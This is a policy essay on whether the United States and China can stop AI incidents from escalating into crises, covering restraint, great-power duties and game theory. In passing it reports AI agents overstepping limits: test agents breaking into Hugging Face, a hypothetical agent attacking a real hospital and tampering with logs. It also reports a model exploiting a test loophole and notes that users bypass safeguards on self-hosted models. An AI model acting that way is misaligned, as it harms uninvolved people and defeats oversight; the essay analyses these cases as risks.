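# Can the United States and China Keep AI Risks from Becoming a Global Crisis? Great-Power Responsibility and Mutual Restraint

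## How an AI failure could become an international crisis

The United States and China develop nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they are military rivals. When an AI system in one country fails badly, or someone uses it to cause harm, the damage can spread to the other country, whose government has to decide how to interpret it. Scholars and officials on both sides ask whether Washington and Beijing can keep such an event from becoming a global crisis.

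Mutual restraint means that each side limits what it builds, deploys or does on condition that the other does the same. Great-power responsibility is the claim that the most powerful states have special duties to preserve international order and prevent shared disasters. Governments can practise mutual restraint out of self-interest, without accepting those special duties.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as a browser or a command line, with little human direction. An agent that errs may delete a database, not just give a bad answer as a chatbot would. An AI incident occurs when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm, by accident or through misuse. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI of any kind,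 while in other writing superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability.

### Three sources of danger

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Misuse is different because the system does what someone, such as a criminal gang or a government, tells it to do. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, the security scholar Xiao Qian worries most about cyber-attacks and biology. In these fields, AI may let small groups do what once took a state laboratory.

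Military use of AI can be dangerous even when nothing malfunctions. Software that sorts radar tracks or ranks targets in seconds leaves commanders less time to question its output, and they may act on a wrong answer presented with high confidence. This is most dangerous in nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which a state orders, releases or holds back its nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, nevertheless thinks a complete ban on AI in this area is unrealistic and wants the two governments to look for red lines that both can accept.

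How far the two governments' interests align depends on the kind of incident. Neither gains from a runaway AI agent or from terrorists with a new virus. But a state that uses AI to break into its rival's power grid does gain, or believes it does, and both armed forces hope to benefit from faster decisions. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that she divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks with AI. The victim has to decide early, and on poor evidence, which kind it faces. Xiao fears that as systems grow more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell malfunction from attack and may mistake a failure for a hostile act.

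### An attack that nobody ordered

Sisson's colleague Kyle Chan told VOA that the two governments would probably want to warn each other about incidents such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

In a hypothetical case, an American company asks an AI agent to break into a copy of a hospital records program as a practice task. Someone has left the test network open to the internet, and the agent finds the real program running on servers in a Chinese province. It treats those servers as part of the exercise and locks their databases while it works. Hospital wards go back to paper records, ambulances divert to the next city, and two patients die.

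By Saturday, Chinese investigators know that the intruder came through rented servers in a third country, that the code is professional, and that the logs are gone. The evidence could fit an American intelligence operation, a gang seeking a ransom, or a runaway test of an AI agent, since agents can also tamper with logs.

The company's engineers notice on Saturday that something went wrong, but they do not know how much, and the lawyers want to find out before anyone calls Washington. On Sunday, Beijing asks whether the United States ordered an attack. American officials check with their own agencies, find nothing, and truthfully answer that it did not. On Tuesday, Chinese analysts trace some of the traffic to an American firm, which makes the denial look like a lie. The company does not call Washington until Wednesday.

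In this scenario, China's leaders wrongly blame the United States and retaliate with a cyber-attack they consider equal in size, on the scheduling system of an American port. American leaders see an unprovoked attack that is plainly the work of a government, and they retaliate. Each government now has a real grievance against the other. Military AI could make matters worse if tools that match intrusions to known culprits or draft options for a response cut the time for deciding from days to hours. The countries' roles could just as easily be reversed.

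One can write the chain as a product:

P(crisis) = P(harm) × P(suspicion | harm) × P(silence | harm and suspicion) × P(retaliation | all of these)

Here "harm" is a serious accident across the border within a year, "suspicion" means that the victim is inclined to believe it was an attack, and "silence" means that no believable explanation arrives in time. Nobody has measured these probabilities. With made-up values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the product is 0.005, or one chance in 200 a year. Halving any one factor lowers the result to one in 400. Lowering the first means limiting what companies build and test, while lowering the others takes preparation, a telephone line and some patience. If companies run ten times as many agents, accidents may well become more frequent and cancel out the benefit of a better telephone line.

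Restraint by the company beforehand would stop this chain of events on Friday evening, before the agent reaches the hospital. The company could keep agents with hacking skills off any network with a route to the internet, or postpone the test until it can contain the agent.

After the incident, the company can tell its own government on Saturday, and the government can tell Beijing on Sunday through an incident channel, an agreed line by which one government warns or questions another about an AI incident. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring the big AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for passing the news on. Without the domestic rule, the company might not report the incident, and American officials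 would have nothing to tell Beijing.

Even a prompt call can go unanswered or be disbelieved. A Bloomberg columnist, writing in Mint, recalls that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon affair, and adds that such lines work only after the fact. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the message needs supporting evidence, such as the agent's records, which the company and perhaps the intelligence services would rather keep secret. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. These problems are one reason to start with confidence-building measures, modest steps such as notification or information exchange that reduce fear and misreading between rivals. Officials who have already shared information about smaller accidents have some basis for judging the next explanation.

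### Why these two countries matter most

The United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train the notable AI models in a public database, according to a tally by the writer Dror Poleg. The gap between the two countries is large, though its size depends on what one counts.

The gap between American and Chinese AI is most often measured in months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score. By that score, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026, the American government's testing body, CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) then found that this Chinese model, released in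 June, roughly matched an OpenAI model from the previous December.

In July the Chinese firm Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests. Axios responded with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which claimed more than the evidence supported. British and American government testers found the model significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap between Chinese and American models at up to nine months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half months.

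Other sources report a very small gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the distance between the two countries' top models as almost completely closed, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 percent. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview, a leading American model, but scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a gap. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, the same two models scored 41.7% and 80.1%.

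Measuring the gap in months can also mislead. "Six months behind" means that the leader was at this level six months ago, not that the follower needs six months to catch up. The comparisons cover only models that testers can access, so they leave out whatever a company keeps in its own laboratory. They also miss breadth. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.2's successor is probably narrower than its American rivals, and many laboratories buy training data for the very benchmarks on which they lag. An average can hide the skill that matters, such as hacking, where CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with an American model only four months older.

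None of this measures safety. Mint reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the risks that worry American companies. But the same column mentions a security firm's finding that Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment, so a lag of some months seems to offer little protection.

The gap in computing power, or compute, is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. In November it put Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Epoch AI's figures give a national ratio of about seven to one, while 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly sixteen to one. Smuggling is one reason to doubt any such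 ratio. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute through 2025, but the range around it is very wide.

A country's total number of AI chips does not show who uses them. Most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI. Comparing companies is more informative. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers together. But compute mainly affects who can train the next frontier model. Running one dangerous agent takes far less, so an accident can still start in a country with a tenth of the chips.

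Open-weight models spread the danger further because anyone can download and run them. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Most leading Chinese firms release their best models this way, unlike most American frontier developers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's score. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase among the American companies that have adopted Chinese models on local servers. Price is a large part of the appeal. In a test that the article describes, building a mock shop website cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5.

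CAISI warns that users who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however strong they are. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software, so there was little to bypass. The developer cannot recall a copy and may never learn what it did. In the hospital case, no company would have records to hand over. The attacker's use of a Chinese model would also be weak evidence that the attacker was Chinese.

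### Four kinds of restraint

Restraint on building means limiting which AI systems a country's developers train, or how fast they train them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for this, which he calls pacing, but says American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. The size of that lead, in months, therefore matters a great deal politically. Yet Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Many of them first wanted tighter export controls, which are legal limits on selling or renting technology abroad, in this case mainly advanced AI chips for China. These controls hold back a rival, but they are not mutual restraint, because China has agreed to nothing in return.

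Restraint on release concerns whether a finished model goes to everyone, only to vetted customers, or to nobody outside the company. It would be most effective against gangs seeking ransom. But competition encourages wider release. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the US Treasury secretary wants more American open-source models to counter China's.

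Restraint on military use includes promises such as keeping the decision to fire nuclear weapons under human control, which the two presidents agreed to in 2024. These promises are hard to verify because armed forces hide the systems an inspector would need to see. Sun expects little openness about nuclear systems in the near term.

Restraint in responding applies after harm has occurred. A government asks questions before making accusations, waits for evidence, and limits its response to steps it can reverse. It can adopt this rule on its own, without giving up chips or models. Experts can work out the details in track 2 dialogues, which are talks between people who do not formally represent their governments. Tsinghua and Brookings have held 14 rounds of such talks on AI and security since 2019. Restraint would be hardest on the Tuesday of the hospital case, when leaders would have to wait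 another day even though patients had died and evidence pointed to an American company.

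## The argument that great powers owe restraint, and the case against it

A government may wait another day for evidence before acting simply because it fears a war. Some scholars think powerful governments also owe this restraint to the rest of the world, because people elsewhere would suffer in a crisis they did nothing to cause. The more common view in Washington is that safety depends on staying ahead of China.

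### An argument from Tsinghua University

Ahead of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, asked whether the world's two largest powers can act responsibly enough to keep AI risks from becoming crises for everyone. She thinks this matters more than who builds the best models. Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which published the article and holds the track 2 talks with Brookings. Her argument runs roughly like this:

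1. Some grave AI risks, such as AI-assisted cyber-attacks and new pathogens, cross borders, and no country can manage them alone.
2. China and the United States lead the world in AI, so their decisions shape these risks for every country.
3. A state whose decisions shape a danger to everyone has a responsibility to reduce it.
4. If each state treats every advance by the other as its own loss, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult, and a malfunction starts to look like an attack.
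5. So both states have a responsibility to cooperate on AI safety, even while they compete.

Xiao never states the third step, though the moral conclusion depends on it. In much of her article she appeals instead to self-interest, since neither country gains if small groups misuse AI. A duty adds little when the two countries' interests coincide like this. It matters when restraint requires them to give something up and mostly helps others, for example if an American company delays a profitable product because criminals would use it mainly against hospitals in poorer countries.

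She asks for more expert talks, better communication about major incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and confidence-building measures. These requests are modest, since none would limit what either country builds. An American official would quickly notice that she also asks Washington to change its mindset but asks nothing similar of Beijing.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao puts more of the blame on the idea of a race. If the aim is to win, speed comes first, sharing information becomes politically sensitive, and officials read even the other side's precautions as hostile moves. She suggests managing risks separately from the competition over capabilities. For example, the two countries could run parallel exercises in which a system failure resembles an attack. The separation is hard to maintain in practice, though. An AI system that finds flaws in software is both a capability and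 a risk, so a government that shares what it knows about the risk also reveals something about the capability.

### Why rank might bring duties

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, gave the classic account of great-power responsibility in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). States have no government above them, but Bull thought they still keep a rough order through shared rules and practices, one of which is management by the great powers. He defined a great power as a state with front-rank military strength that other states, and its own leaders and people, recognise as having special rights and duties. Bull did not count Napoleon's France as a great power, despite its military strength, because it lacked this recognition.

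In Bull's account, the rights of great powers include a say in any question that affects the peace of the whole system. In return, they have to adjust their policies to help keep order, above all by avoiding or controlling crises among themselves. The hospital case is such a crisis, and the duty Bull describes would require a great power to ask questions before retaliating.

Bull was describing a practice more than recommending one. The duties last only as long as the great powers accept them and other states go along. In a 1980 article, *The Great Irresponsibles?*, he doubted that the United States and the Soviet Union still behaved in a way that earned them this standing. His theory explains what weaker states can expect in return for their deference, but it gives no assurance that strong states will restrain themselves.

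*Special Responsibilities* (2012), by Mlada Bukovansky, Ian Clark and four co-authors, starts from the fact that states are equal in law but very unequal in power. Governments deal with some common problems by giving certain states heavier duties than others. The book examines nuclear weapons, climate change and global finance. In all three cases, power alone does not settle who owes what, because governments bargain over the duties and the states that take them on have to answer to others.

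Bargaining over special responsibilities can get bitter, as it did in climate policy. In the UN climate convention of 1992, industrial countries agreed to lead in cutting emissions. Five years later, the US Senate objected to any treaty that would limit rich countries' emissions but not China's. AI has no comparable bargain, since no treaty gives the United States and China special duties and they answer to no common body. On this account, their special responsibility for AI is still only a claim that others may or may not persuade them to accept.

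Chinese officials have described their country as a responsible major country since the late 1990s, when Beijing took credit for not devaluing its currency during the Asian financial crisis. In 2005 the American diplomat Robert Zoellick urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder", meaning that it should support an international order the United States had largely built. Chinese writers usually mean something else by responsibility. In the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao says the two countries' responsibilities come from their technology, industry and influence. He wants them to lead by example but rejects a "G2", a world run by two governments. His co-author Qi Haotian thinks the two should share responsibility for the dangers of military AI, and warns that otherwise they could lose their security even if they win the race.

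Chinese officials also see helping poorer countries obtain AI as responsible conduct. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports that in July China's UN ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, presented his country as a pioneer of such help. On this view, a Chinese company that gives away a strong open-weight model is doing its duty. American testers at CAISI worry about such releases because users can bypass the models' safeguards. The two governments could both sincerely claim to act responsibly while doing opposite things.

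### Capability, causation and status

On one view, whoever can prevent a disaster without excessive sacrifice ought to do so, regardless of who caused the danger. This duty falls more heavily on the United States, which by Epoch AI's estimate has about seven times China's computing power. *America First*, an essay on slowing AI progress, goes further and asks whether the United States could slow progress alone, arguing that no other country can produce a frontier model. Coordination with China would then matter only if China might otherwise overtake the United States. But an American slowdown does not stop a Chinese model that is only months behind, and it cannot recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. China, for its part, can decide whether the next strong open-weight model is released.

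A duty can also come from having caused the danger, and international law has a similar principle. In the Trail Smelter case, arbitrators held Canada responsible in 1941 for fumes from a private smelter that damaged land in Washington State. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. By this standard the American side bears more responsibility so far, since OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face.

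Chinese companies could argue that they have caused less of the danger. Mint reports that Eric Xu of Huawei went further, suggesting that Chinese developers may need to speed up until they too can feel the risks. This makes sense as an engineering point, because it is hard to study a problem that your systems do not have, but it is an odd moral position, since China would have to add to the danger before it shared the responsibility. More generally, a duty based on causation is hard to assign before any harm has occurred, and in the hospital case nobody can establish the cause until Wednesday.

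A state's own claim to leadership is the weakest basis for saying it owes restraint. Other countries can quote that claim back at it, as they can with China when Global Times, a state newspaper, calls the country a "responsible AI player". But Trump claims American leadership as a prize, not as an office with duties. For Bull, the claim would not be enough anyway, because other states must also recognise the status.

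Whether duties depend on a country's capability or on its part in causing the risks, the United States seems to owe more than China, at least for now. Mutual restraint on equal terms therefore needs another basis, most likely a bargain that each side thinks worth keeping.

### The case for staying ahead

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, has tried to combine restraint with an American lead, and gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could seize the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not show how he arrived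 at that time frame.

His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of other companies.

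In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, policy commentator Aditya Sinha describes four levels of agreement with China that Amodei sets out, starting with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and ending with a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. At the same time, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China, tighten security at AI companies and crack down on unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

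*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei on why any American slowdown should last no longer than the American lead. If American companies slowed down for longer, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the risks the Americans were trying to prevent. Even if the Chinese projects escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

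Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of work on safety would greatly reduce the danger, but American companies acting alone could gain only about seven months, which is their average lead over China as measured by Epoch AI. The rest of the time would have to come from China slowing down, either by agreement or because it lacks chips. Chip controls might lengthen the lead, but they also make an agreement harder to reach.

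The general case for staying ahead can be made even if Americans are no wiser than Chinese leaders. It starts from the observation that nobody can stop every developer, so someone will build far more capable systems. The first country to have them may gain an advantage in intelligence, hacking and weapons that its rival cannot quickly undo. If that country is China, the party in charge faces no competitive elections or independent courts. A comfortable lead also gives a country time to stop and test its systems, which neither country has when they are level.

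In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has also published two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because policymakers tightened chip controls and stopped distillation. In the other, policymakers failed to act and China is close to the frontier. Chhabra also testified that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first, by which he means a duty to one country's citizens rather than the duty to everyone that Xiao has in mind.

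Trump made a simpler version of the argument in September, when he said "Whoever wins AI wins," according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety and called the loss of the American edge a national security threat. Amodei wants to use the lead to allow for more caution, but Trump wants to keep it, and a lead provides no extra time for safety work if the leader never slows down.

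Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser until 2025, thinks competition makes diplomacy more necessary. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that he worked hard to keep the American lead, and that it would be deeply irresponsible for the two countries to race ahead without discussing the dangers. He also says that superpowers bear responsibility for managing the risks of powerful technologies, which puts him closer to Bull than most people who have held his job.

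Critics doubt that a lead in AI would do what its defenders expect. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the United States needs to lead in, how large the lead must be, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when wars also depend on factories, energy, minerals and logistics. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees little reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This is the most serious objection, because a lead does not by itself prevent a loss of control, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a company at the frontier.

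*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* raises a different objection, that a country's authoritarian rule at home does not show that it threatens others. That is true, but a leader who faces few checks at home also faces few when he considers using force abroad. Beijing claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. The danger is not imaginary, though the critics are right that people who defend the lead often assert it without giving evidence.

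### Safety as a trap

Many Chinese commentators see the American debate about safety as a way to hold China back. After Amodei's essay appeared, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global AI governance. A Global Times editorial went further, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of making the rules.

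The suspicion is reasonable, because some of the loudest warnings come from companies that are ahead. Amodei pairs his proposed slowdown with measures to slow China even more, and says openly that the slowdown must end before China catches up. Any rule that halts progress at the frontier also keeps the current leaders ahead. Sinha makes the same point about certificates for powerful models, which would lock in the companies' ranking on the day the rule took effect. Xin Qiang of Fudan University in Shanghai told Global Times that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages.

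Americans have their own version of the argument. Sinha reports that Trump called fear of AI a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler had offered an answer in 1971, arguing that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

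However, a warning can be self-serving and still be true. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, even if Amodei stands to gain from mentioning it. Sinha also argues that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in March weakens the theory that the company has captured its regulator.

The best evidence against the trap theory comes from China. The government released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, with a more detailed classification of risks. According to Mint, version 3.0 followed a year later, with an English edition apparently meant for Western readers. Version 3.0 says that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for attention and vigilance over whether this could exceed human control. This is very close to Amodei's first reason for slowing down, though calling for vigilance does not commit anyone to slowing down. Researchers at DeepSeek,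 including its founder Liang Wenfeng, have also warned that agents can behave in untrustworthy ways. Neither the government nor these researchers have an obvious reason to invent a danger that would hold their own country back.

Chinese officials also fear American AI in particular. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that hostile forces were using AI for propaganda against China, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi*, a Polish report. He named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as models that others use as weapons. A minister who believes this has reason to want limits on American models, but also to want Chinese models that can match them.

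The trap argument is therefore stronger against Amodei's package than against his warning. Other company heads seem to have noticed the difference. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all endorsed the essay in general terms but did not comment on its proposals about China, TVN24 reports. Separating safety talks from chip policy would address much of the Chinese complaint, but American officials who see chips as their best source of leverage would probably refuse. Washington has also accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models, ABC News reports, and Beijing has accused Washington of wanting a monopoly.

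### An agreement that binds only the honest party

A promise by both governments to limit how fast their AI systems improve would be hard to verify. An observer can count missiles in a satellite photograph, but Sinha notes that a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Cheating could bring a large advantage, and the other side might learn of it too late. Information also leaks from American companies. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly accused the industry of disregarding the danger, and reporters covered it within days. A Chinese researcher who exposed a secret project would face far greater risks. China might therefore be able to break an agreement that the United States had to keep.

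Beijing can make a similar complaint about Washington. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. In 2019 it left a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles, after accusing Russia of cheating. A Chinese negotiator has to consider what the next president will do, and the current one says the only safeguard AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Most supporters of an agreement do not propose relying on trust. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, wanted the two governments to use their September talks to share concerns about losing control of AI and start discussing the pace of its development, but did not expect a treaty. It judged that passing up the opportunity would be more foolish than trying. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that the two presidents only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI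 poses risks to both countries.

The objection is serious for limits on AI development, where a secret violation could change the balance of power, but it matters much less for promises to report accidents or to wait for evidence before retaliating, because a government gives up little by keeping such promises even if the other does not. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* concerns slower development, which is the harder kind of restraint, and whether anyone could verify compliance with it is largely a technical question.

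### Two powers and the rest of the world

A bargain between the United States and China could decide which AI systems everyone else may use, even though nobody outside the two countries chose their leaders. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) observes that middle powers, influential countries below the first rank, often hope to help set the rules for AI even though they lack the chips to build frontier models. It puts the European Union's share of world AI computing capacity at about 5% and suggests that such countries pool their resources. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, asks whether countries outside the contest will have any influence over the rules. Sinha adds that, for India, every measure that slows China also slows third parties.

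Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes the same objection to Amodei's plan. It proposes a UN process on verification, with the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks at the centre of setting standards. A body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition would have the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. China has backed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Global Times describes as the first intergovernmental body of its kind, but a body sponsored by China has its own legitimacy problem in Washington.

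The objection has less force when the two powers restrain only themselves. A government needs no one's permission to keep its companies' hacking agents off the open internet, or to wait a day before retaliating. But it does need some kind of consent to tell an Indian company which models to build, or to agree with the other power to stop releasing open-weight models that thousands of foreign businesses rely on. Sun's rejection of a G2 seems to allow for this distinction, since leading by example binds only the leaders. In practice, though, limits on American and Chinese companies would affect almost everyone, because so few others make frontier models. The two governments could at least tell other countries about incidents that may reach them, and no plausible secrecy rule would prevent them from warning a hospital in a third country.

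### Companies hold the technology

Bull wrote about states with armies, but private companies build America's frontier models. Sullivan lists this among the ways AI differs from nuclear arms control, because negotiators have to involve many competing developers. Mint counts nearly 1,000 large language models in China, which would be hard for any ministry to monitor. A promise by either president would do little if companies did not follow it.

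According to The Korea Times, nine of the 12 leading AI companies have set their own thresholds for when a model is powerful enough to need extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. Amodei's outside evaluators could check whether companies respect their thresholds. Sinha objects that bank examiners work for the supervisor, while these evaluators would work under contract with the company they examine, which would keep a narrow power to redact their findings. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, and asks why the AI industry should then be allowed to police itself.

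The legal answer is fairly clear, since the smelter at Trail was private too. A state can license, inspect and fine a company, and can decide what it may export. But Sinha reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI killed a plan for an industry self-regulator in August with three phone calls to the president. A government that companies can influence so easily may not use its legal power to restrain them. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation, arguing that the size of the risk depends on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Any such law would have to pass the Congress that Johnson described.

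### What people in the two countries think

Polls only partly show whether the public would support restraint. When Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The question did not mention China, so it left out the objection that Trump and Johnson consider decisive.

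American executives also take the risks seriously. Global Times cites a flash poll at a Yale School of Management event in September 2026, where 93% of attendees called AI safety threats real, but it does not give the number of respondents or the exact question. The attendees may not be typical of executives, and someone can think a threat is real without wanting to slow AI development.

In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 23,685 adults in 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Online samples in China tend to be more urban and better educated than the population, and people there may be careful about what they tell a pollster. The statement also concerns everyday products, not frontier models. No comparable survey appears to have asked ordinary citizens or AI experts in both countries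 whether they would accept limits on AI if the other country did the same.

How leaders talk about the other country may affect whether the two countries cooperate. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times in Singapore, Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate against a common threat. He admits that the study did not cover the political leaders who make the decisions. He advises talking about what both countries stand to lose, which he thinks they could agree on more easily than what each stands to gain.

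## What models of racing and restraint show

Advice to talk about shared losses assumes that two governments that fear the same disaster will both hold back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test this assumption. Its models include little about the two countries beyond their options and how much they value each result, so it is possible to work out exactly when fear of a shared disaster can stop a race.

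### A worked example

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may run off after a hare if they doubt one another. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. Two countries can be in both games at once, with a prisoner's dilemma over the pace of AI development and a stag hunt over accident reports.

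Suppose each country chooses once between restraint and racing. Leaving disaster aside, they get 4 each if both restrain and 2 each if both race. A country that races alone gets 5, and the other gets 0. If anyone races, a disaster that costs both countries 10 occurs with probability d. The numbers are made up, but they give each country these expected payoffs:

| | Other country restrains | Other country races |
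|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | −10d |
| **Race** | 5 − 10d | 2 − 10d |

Let p be the probability, in one country's eyes, that the other will restrain. Restraint is at least as good as racing when

4p − 10d(1 − p) ≥ 5p + 2(1 − p) − 10d

The term −10d appears on both sides and drops out, which leaves p(1 + 10d) ≥ 2, or

p ≥ 2 / (1 + 10d)

With no risk of disaster (d = 0), restraint would be the better choice only if the probability of the other side's restraint (p) were at least 2, which is impossible, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At d = 0.1, a country needs to be certain that the other will restrain. When d is above 0.1, the game becomes an assurance game. At d = 0.2, restraint is the better choice if p is at least two thirds, and at d = 0.5, one third is enough. A government that has no idea what its rival will do, and puts the odds at 50-50, should restrain only if d is at least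 0.3.

If the other country is certain to race, restraint yields −10d and racing yields 2 − 10d. Racing is better by 2 points however large d is, because one country's restraint does not remove the risk of a disaster that threatens both. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. A high risk makes mutual restraint an equilibrium too, but it does not stop mutual racing from being one.

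The result can change if two racers are more dangerous than one. A country that joins the race still gains 2 points, but it loses 1 point for every 0.1 it adds to the probability of disaster, so it does better to stay out if it would add more than 0.2. That condition is hard to meet. If the two projects can fail independently, each with probability q, the second adds q(1 − q), which exceeds 0.2 only when q is between about 28% and 72%. At lower values of q, the second project adds too little risk to outweigh the 2-point gain, and at higher values the first project would probably cause the disaster anyway.

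Restraint also requires both governments to see the danger. If American leaders put d at 0.05 and Chinese leaders put it at 0.2, the Americans race whatever the Chinese do, and the Chinese, if they know this, race too.

### Capability, safety and enmity

In the example, a country either races or does not, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each competitor chooses how careful to be. This model, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has shaped most later work on AI races.

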